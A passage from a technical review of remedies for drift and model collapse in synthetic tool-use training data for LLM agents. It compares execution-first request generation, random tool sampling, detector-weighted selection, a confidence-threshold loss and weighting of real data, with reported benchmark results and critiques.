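  "request": { "source": "model", "version": "generator-r2", "parent": "r02-001954" },
  "calls": { "source": "model", "version": "assistant-r2" },
  "replies": { "source": "coded environment", "version": "flights-1.4" },
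  "seed": 81,
  "filters": { "schema": "pass", "verifier": "fail" },
  "used_for_training": false
}
```

The developer should keep rejected records, with their labels, to compare the data before and after filtering. If vague requests have become rarer only in the filtered data, the filter caused the loss, but if they were already rarer before filtering, the generator has changed. The "parent" field lets the developer trace a request back through earlier rounds and remove everything derived from a faulty batch.

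In each round, the developer compares equal-sized samples of the new data with the sealed set as well as the previous round, because small changes between rounds are easy to miss. A tool that loses a tenth of its share every round falls from 10% to 3.5% in ten rounds. The schema checks, the embedding model and the judge, including its instructions and settings, must stay the same throughout. The classifier is an exception, since the developer has to retrain it on each round's data using the same method. A hosted model can change without notice, so it is safer to keep a copy of an open model and have it grade the same fixed records every round. People should also review a small sample to catch what a frozen judge wrongly accepts.

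Repeating the whole experiment with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. A control arm helps identify the cause of drift. It can retrain on the same human-written data every round, as in the biomedical experiment, or keep the generator frozen while only the assistant learns, as Acikgoz and colleagues did in one of their tests. If the requests drift as much with a frozen generator as with a retrained one, retraining the generator isn't the cause.

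The developer should also choose the alarm thresholds in advance. Seven measures over ten rounds give 70 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. Thresholds based on whole control runs avoid this problem.

A developer who adjusts the generator after every comparison with the held-out requests gradually fits it to that sample, even if the generator never trains on those requests. A second held-out sample, used only after the last round, would show whether the synthetic data had become more realistic or had only improved on the chosen measures.

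## Trials of remedies

To correct drift, researchers have tried writing the request after the tool calls, choosing tools and topics without the model, and changing what a model learns from a mixture of real and generated data. The trials on tool calls each covered one round of generation and training. The trials over repeated rounds used ordinary text, images or statistical models, so their results may not carry over to tool calls.

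### Running the calls before writing the request

A model that writes a request before any tools are called may ask for something that none of the available tools can provide. Three teams avoided this by having a model write the request afterwards, from the results of calls to working tools.

For the Firefly dataset, Lu and colleagues collected about 3,000 MCP servers, of which roughly 900 offered any tools. A language model screened these and kept 240, with 993 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then explored the tools on the live servers, choosing at each step from a random selection of tools that could use the results so far. From each record of calls, the model picked some results and wrote a request that those results would answer. One request was to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart, which takes two look-ups of domain records. A model acting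 as judge then rejected 45% of the 9,275 tasks, leaving 5,144.

The screening removed every server that required a login or kept information from one call to the next, which limited the kinds of task the dataset could contain. A dataset built this way could include `search_flights` but probably not `book_flight`.

In *Emerging from Ground*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 728 tools from 100 popular MCP servers for a method they call RISE. GPT-4o wrote single calls, and the researchers ran each one on its real server and discarded those that failed. GPT-4o then joined the working calls into longer chains and wrote a request for each chain. Because the calls ran separately, a chain could still contain an identifier that no earlier call had returned. Users rarely know such identifiers, so GPT-4o replaced them in the request with phrases like "that order".

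In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) started with an abstract plan, such as matching a company's name, retrieving its accounts and analysing them. A search program assigned a compatible tool to each step, took starting values from the available data, and ran the whole sequence. If the sequence succeeded, a model wrote three requests for it. One gave every detail, one left some out, and one stated only a broad goal.

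The table shows what happened when the three teams trained models on their data.

| Training data | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 200 tasks from the same dataset | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Tau2-Bench, shop | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Tau2-Bench, telecoms | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MCP-Atlas | 19.4% | 26.0% |
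| Xiong and colleagues | five models, 7B to 8B | same dataset, actions match the user's intent | 15.2% | 50.4% |
| Ouajdi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | same dataset, model gives a final answer | 53.5% | 86.0% |
| Ouajdi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | same dataset, numbers in the answer are right | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Lu and colleagues' results on other benchmarks are the strongest evidence here, because a model can score higher on its own dataset just by learning the dataset's style. Ouajdi and colleagues' model learned to finish its tasks but rarely gave the right numbers.

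In Xiong and colleagues' results, the match with the user's intent improved by an average of 35.3 points and task completion rose by 27.3 points, though their abstract gives 35.3 as the gain in task completion. They also trained the models to prefer correct calls over altered ones, such as a call with "cheapest" changed to "most expensive". This added only about one point to the intent score, since ordinary fine-tuning on the correct examples had already raised it by 34.

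Ouajdi and colleagues report that 80.8% of their call sequences were valid, compared with 15% for the pipeline behind Toucan-1.5M, which writes requests first. The two rates probably don't measure the same thing, because Toucan's pipeline filters its examples in several stages, whereas the 80.8% describes call sequences that did not yet have a request. Ouajdi and colleagues then kept all three requests for each of the 2,587 valid sequences, without filtering the requests themselves.

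They also fine-tuned one Qwen3.5-4B model on their own pipeline's data and another on Toucan's. Their data improved tool choice slightly more, while Toucan's led to a larger increase in the share of tasks that ended in an answer. They tested each model on the benchmark from the pipeline that produced its training data, so the comparison doesn't show which data is better.

### Requests written backwards

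All three teams report that their requests are realistic or natural, but none compared them with requests from real users.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the realism of Ouajdi and colleagues' requests at 9.85 out of 10, compared with 9.35 for Toucan's. Because both datasets scored above 9, the scale can hardly separate good requests from bad ones. An older Gemini model was also one of the eight models that wrote their requests, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style.

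In Xiong and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave requests it had written itself 0.96 for naturalness and ToolBench's requests 0.95. This score covers grammar and fluency, so a request that nobody would make can still score highly.

Only Lu and colleagues had people check a sample of tasks for realism. Annotators rated 50 tasks that the model judge had passed and 50 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. Of the passed tasks, 78% had clear instructions, a single defensible answer and a correct recorded answer, compared with 38% of the rejected ones. The realism ratings were almost the same, at 4.50 out of 5 for passed tasks and 4.28 for rejected ones. This gives little reason to trust the judge's realism scores, though it doesn't prove they are useless, because the judge may have rejected most tasks for other reasons.

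The audit also weakens the claim that working backwards guarantees correct answers. In 20% of the passed tasks, the tools' output did not support every part of the recorded answer. Running the calls ensures that the tools return something, but a model still has to pick out the right facts and copy them accurately.

Working backwards also means that every request has an answer, because a model wrote the request from the answer. The data therefore gives an agent no practice at telling a user that it can't help. Kucia and Gawlik's generated questions have the same gap.

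The model also has the tools' output when it writes the request, and it can include too much of it. Chen and colleagues give an example from DIVE, another dataset that starts from executed calls. The request identifies a Stanford computer scientist by the last four digits of a researcher number, exactly 260 publications with at least ten citations each, and a citation count between 65,000 and 66,000. It then asks for the title of one of the scientist's papers. The request is precise and checkable, but a person who wanted the paper would probably start with the researcher's name.

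Execution-first generation has one advantage for realism, because a filter that runs before a request is written can't favour clear wording over vague wording. Ouajdi and colleagues wrote a high-level or underspecified version for every valid sequence, so these made up a third of their requests. Lu and colleagues gave up some of this advantage by filtering the finished requests and requiring exactly one correct answer, which would exclude a request like "I need to be in Lisbon for a wedding next weekend".

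### Choosing tools and topics outside the model

Chen and colleagues designed DIVE mainly to increase variety. For each task, a program randomly draws a seed topic (such as a drug name), 15 to 50 tools from a pool of 373, and three to five example requests. Claude Sonnet 4 makes up to six tool calls about the topic, then writes a question and answer from the results. It then makes more calls and rewrites the question to use the new evidence. Each task goes through three such iterations.

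To measure the effect, the researchers took 4,000 tasks and had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, solve the version from each iteration.

| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tools used | 58.2% | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| Different call sequences | 892 | 1,321 | 2,348 |
| Different tools per task | 1.89 | 2.24 | 3.15 |
| Calls per task | 4.6 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| Tasks solved | 66.8% | 51.1% | 41.2% |

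These results don't refute model collapse, because nobody retrained Claude between iterations. It never learned from its own earlier questions, and it extended each task with new information from real tools.

Part of the increase also comes from longer tasks. The 4,000 solutions contained about 18,000 calls after the first iteration and 40,000 after the third, so more tools would probably have appeared even if the model's probability of choosing each tool had stayed the same. The number of different tools per task rose by 67%, while calls rose by 120%. Comparing equal numbers of calls would show how much variety the iterations added.

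The random draws could still help in a loop that does retrain the generator, because a program would keep offering rare tools even if the model seldom chose them by itself. The model might not use them, so a developer would need to count the tools it used as well as the tools it received.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether variety matters more than quantity. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,000 trajectories, its average across ten scores from nine benchmarks was 21.9 with data from one domain and 29.9 with data from four. When they used only trajectories of web search and browsing, increasing the number from 12,000 to 48,000 raised the average only from 21.5 to 22.7.

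The comparison may understate the value of more data. Every run lasted 300 training steps, and the paper gives a batch size of 64. If each batch held 64 trajectories, a run used only 19,200 trajectories, so most of the 48,000 search trajectories were never used.

The test results may also be contaminated, because the pool of example requests included tasks from GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, and the researchers later used all three to test the model on what they considered unfamiliar tasks. The examples contained no answers, and it is unclear whether any test questions were among them. The model also improved greatly on benchmarks outside the pool. Its score on a benchmark for financial agents rose from 2% to 34% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

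### Favouring text that looks human

Developers often can't tell which parts of a web dataset came from models. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to estimate the probability $q_i$ that a model wrote passage $i$. They then drew training passages at random with weights proportional to

$$w_i \propto (1-q_i)^b$$

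where a larger $b$ favours human-looking text more strongly. If the detector gives one passage a 20% probability of being machine-written and another 90%, the first is 8 times as likely to enter the training data when $b=1$, and 64 times as likely when $b=2$.

In one trial, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for nine synthetic rounds. In one setting, each round's pool held equal amounts of human and generated text. Compared with training on the whole pool, weighted selection lowered GPT-2's final perplexity by 25.7% when the model sampled freely and by 4.5% when it sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens. For SmolLM2, the reductions under the two sampling methods were 1.5% and 2.5%.

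The selected data gave better results than human text alone. Extra training may explain some of this. The method drew one and a half times as many passages as the pool contained, so when the pool held equal amounts of human and generated text, it drew three times as many passages as the human-only model received.

In some runs, the sampling method mattered more than the detector. Over nine rounds in which every continuation came from the previous model, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 14.8 with free sampling, but to 90.2 when it always chose the most likely token. GPT-2's rose from 29.3 to 58.6 with free sampling and to 82.7 with the most likely token. A developer can easily change the sampling method, although free sampling also made GPT-2's text much less like human writing.

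Drayson and colleagues did not test code or structured output. A tool call contains little prose for a detector to assess, so the method seems better suited to user requests. It also needs some human-written requests in the pool, which many tool-use datasets lack. In a fully generated dataset, the detector could only select the requests it scores as most human-like.

### Ignoring tokens the model already predicts well

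Models tend to be more confident about their own text than about unfamiliar text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, used this difference to change the training loss. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, their loss is

$$L(p)=\begin{cases}-\ln p, & p\le\gamma\\ 0, & p>\gamma\end{cases}$$

A token that the model already predicts with a probability above $\gamma$ no longer affects training, so the model learns more from less predictable text. The method doesn't require knowing which examples are synthetic.

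The researchers explain the idea with a bell curve whose variance shrinks by a constant factor each round. If a developer trains only on values at least $a$ standard deviations from the average, the variance of the remaining data is larger by a factor of

$$\eta(a)=1+\frac{a\,\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $1-\Phi(a)$ is the share of the curve above $a$. Suppose the variance would otherwise shrink by 10% a round. Leaving out the middle 10% of values makes $\eta$ about 1.11, and since $0.9\times1.11\approx1$, the variance stays constant. Leaving out more makes it grow. In the researchers' simulation with 10,000 values per round, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

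Their language experiments included Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and ran for six stages, the first entirely on real data. At each later stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier data, and the researchers added a new batch of real text. The real share eventually fell to about 15%. They report that models trained with the new loss could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance collapsed.

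Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested models on facts, grammar, common sense and mathematics, but not on tool calls. Much of a tool call is predictable, including brackets, quotation marks and parameter names, and all of it must be correct for the call to work. With a threshold of 0.9, training would stop reinforcing a token once its probability passed 0.9. If 30 tokens each had a probability of 0.9, unconstrained sampling would get them all right only about 4% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid these errors but could reduce variety. A safer version might apply the new loss to requests and keep the ordinary loss for calls.

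### Giving real examples more weight

Some developers receive new real data every round but can't keep the old data, for example because privacy law requires them to delete it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) works out how much weight to give the new real data when the rest of the training data comes from the previous model.

For an average, such as the number of passengers in a booking, the calculation extends the earlier one for a real-data anchor. This time, let $v$ be the expected squared error from one batch of real examples alone, $k$ the number of synthetic examples per real one, and $w$ the total weight on the real examples. The error then changes from round to round as

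$$e_{t+1}=w^2v+(1-w)^2\left(e_t+\frac{v}{k}\right)$$

The table shows where the error settles with equal weights and with the best weights.

| Synthetic examples per real one | Real weight if all examples count equally | Final error | Best real weight | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67$v$ | 62% | 0.62$v$ |
| 9 | 10% | 0.53$v$ | 28% | 0.28$v$ |
| 99 | 1% | 0.50$v$ | 10% | 0.10$v$ |

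With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight is $1/1.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He and colleagues found that the same expression also holds for a broad class of regression models and for estimating a distribution without assuming its shape. Weighting helps only a little when the amounts are equal but a lot when most of the data is synthetic.

Giving real requests more weight can also limit a consistent lack of realism. Suppose each generator's requests average two words longer than those it learned from. With nine synthetic requests per real one and equal weights, the training mix would eventually average 18 words too long. With 28% of the weight on real requests, it would average about five words too long.

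He et al. tested their theory on simulated data and one table of real data. To apply it to tool use, a developer would need reliable labels that separate real records from generated ones, and representative real requests in every round.

### What each remedy costs and protects

| Remedy | Tested on | Rounds of synthetic training | Main cost | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requests after the calls | tool calls | 1 | running tools and strong models | validity |
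| Drawing tools and topics with a program | tool calls | 1 | building a large pool of working tools | variety |
| Selection with a detector | text | 9 | running a detector on every example | realism, if human text is available |
| Ignoring confident tokens | text and images | 5 in the language tests | choosing a suitable threshold | variety |
| Weighting real examples | simulated data and one table | repeated rounds | new, labelled real data every round | realism |

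Reported costs for execution-first data vary widely. Ouajdi and colleagues report an average of $0.05 and 30 seconds per accepted sequence, compared with $0.12 and 114 seconds for Toucan's pipeline. Lu and colleagues spent about $47,000, or $9 per finished task. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues' total includes the cost of exploring nearly a thousand tools and collecting the replies for later training.

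Reusing saved tool replies makes training cheaper but can reduce variety. When the agent makes a call, Lu and colleagues' simulator looks for a similar saved call. In their tests, 79% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones, but the simulator answered 35% of all calls with an error because no saved call was close enough. An agent that finds a new but valid way to solve a task may therefore fail and learn to avoid that approach. Some alternative routes still work, since about 24% of the calls in successful attempts differed from the recorded solution.

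Drayson and colleagues used a small detector, with fewer than 200 million parameters, and the changed loss requires almost no extra computing. The human data is the expensive part of both selection and weighting. A developer with no real requests could still get valid calls from execution-first generation and a broader range of tools from random draws, but would have no real examples to bring the wording and mix of requests back toward actual use.
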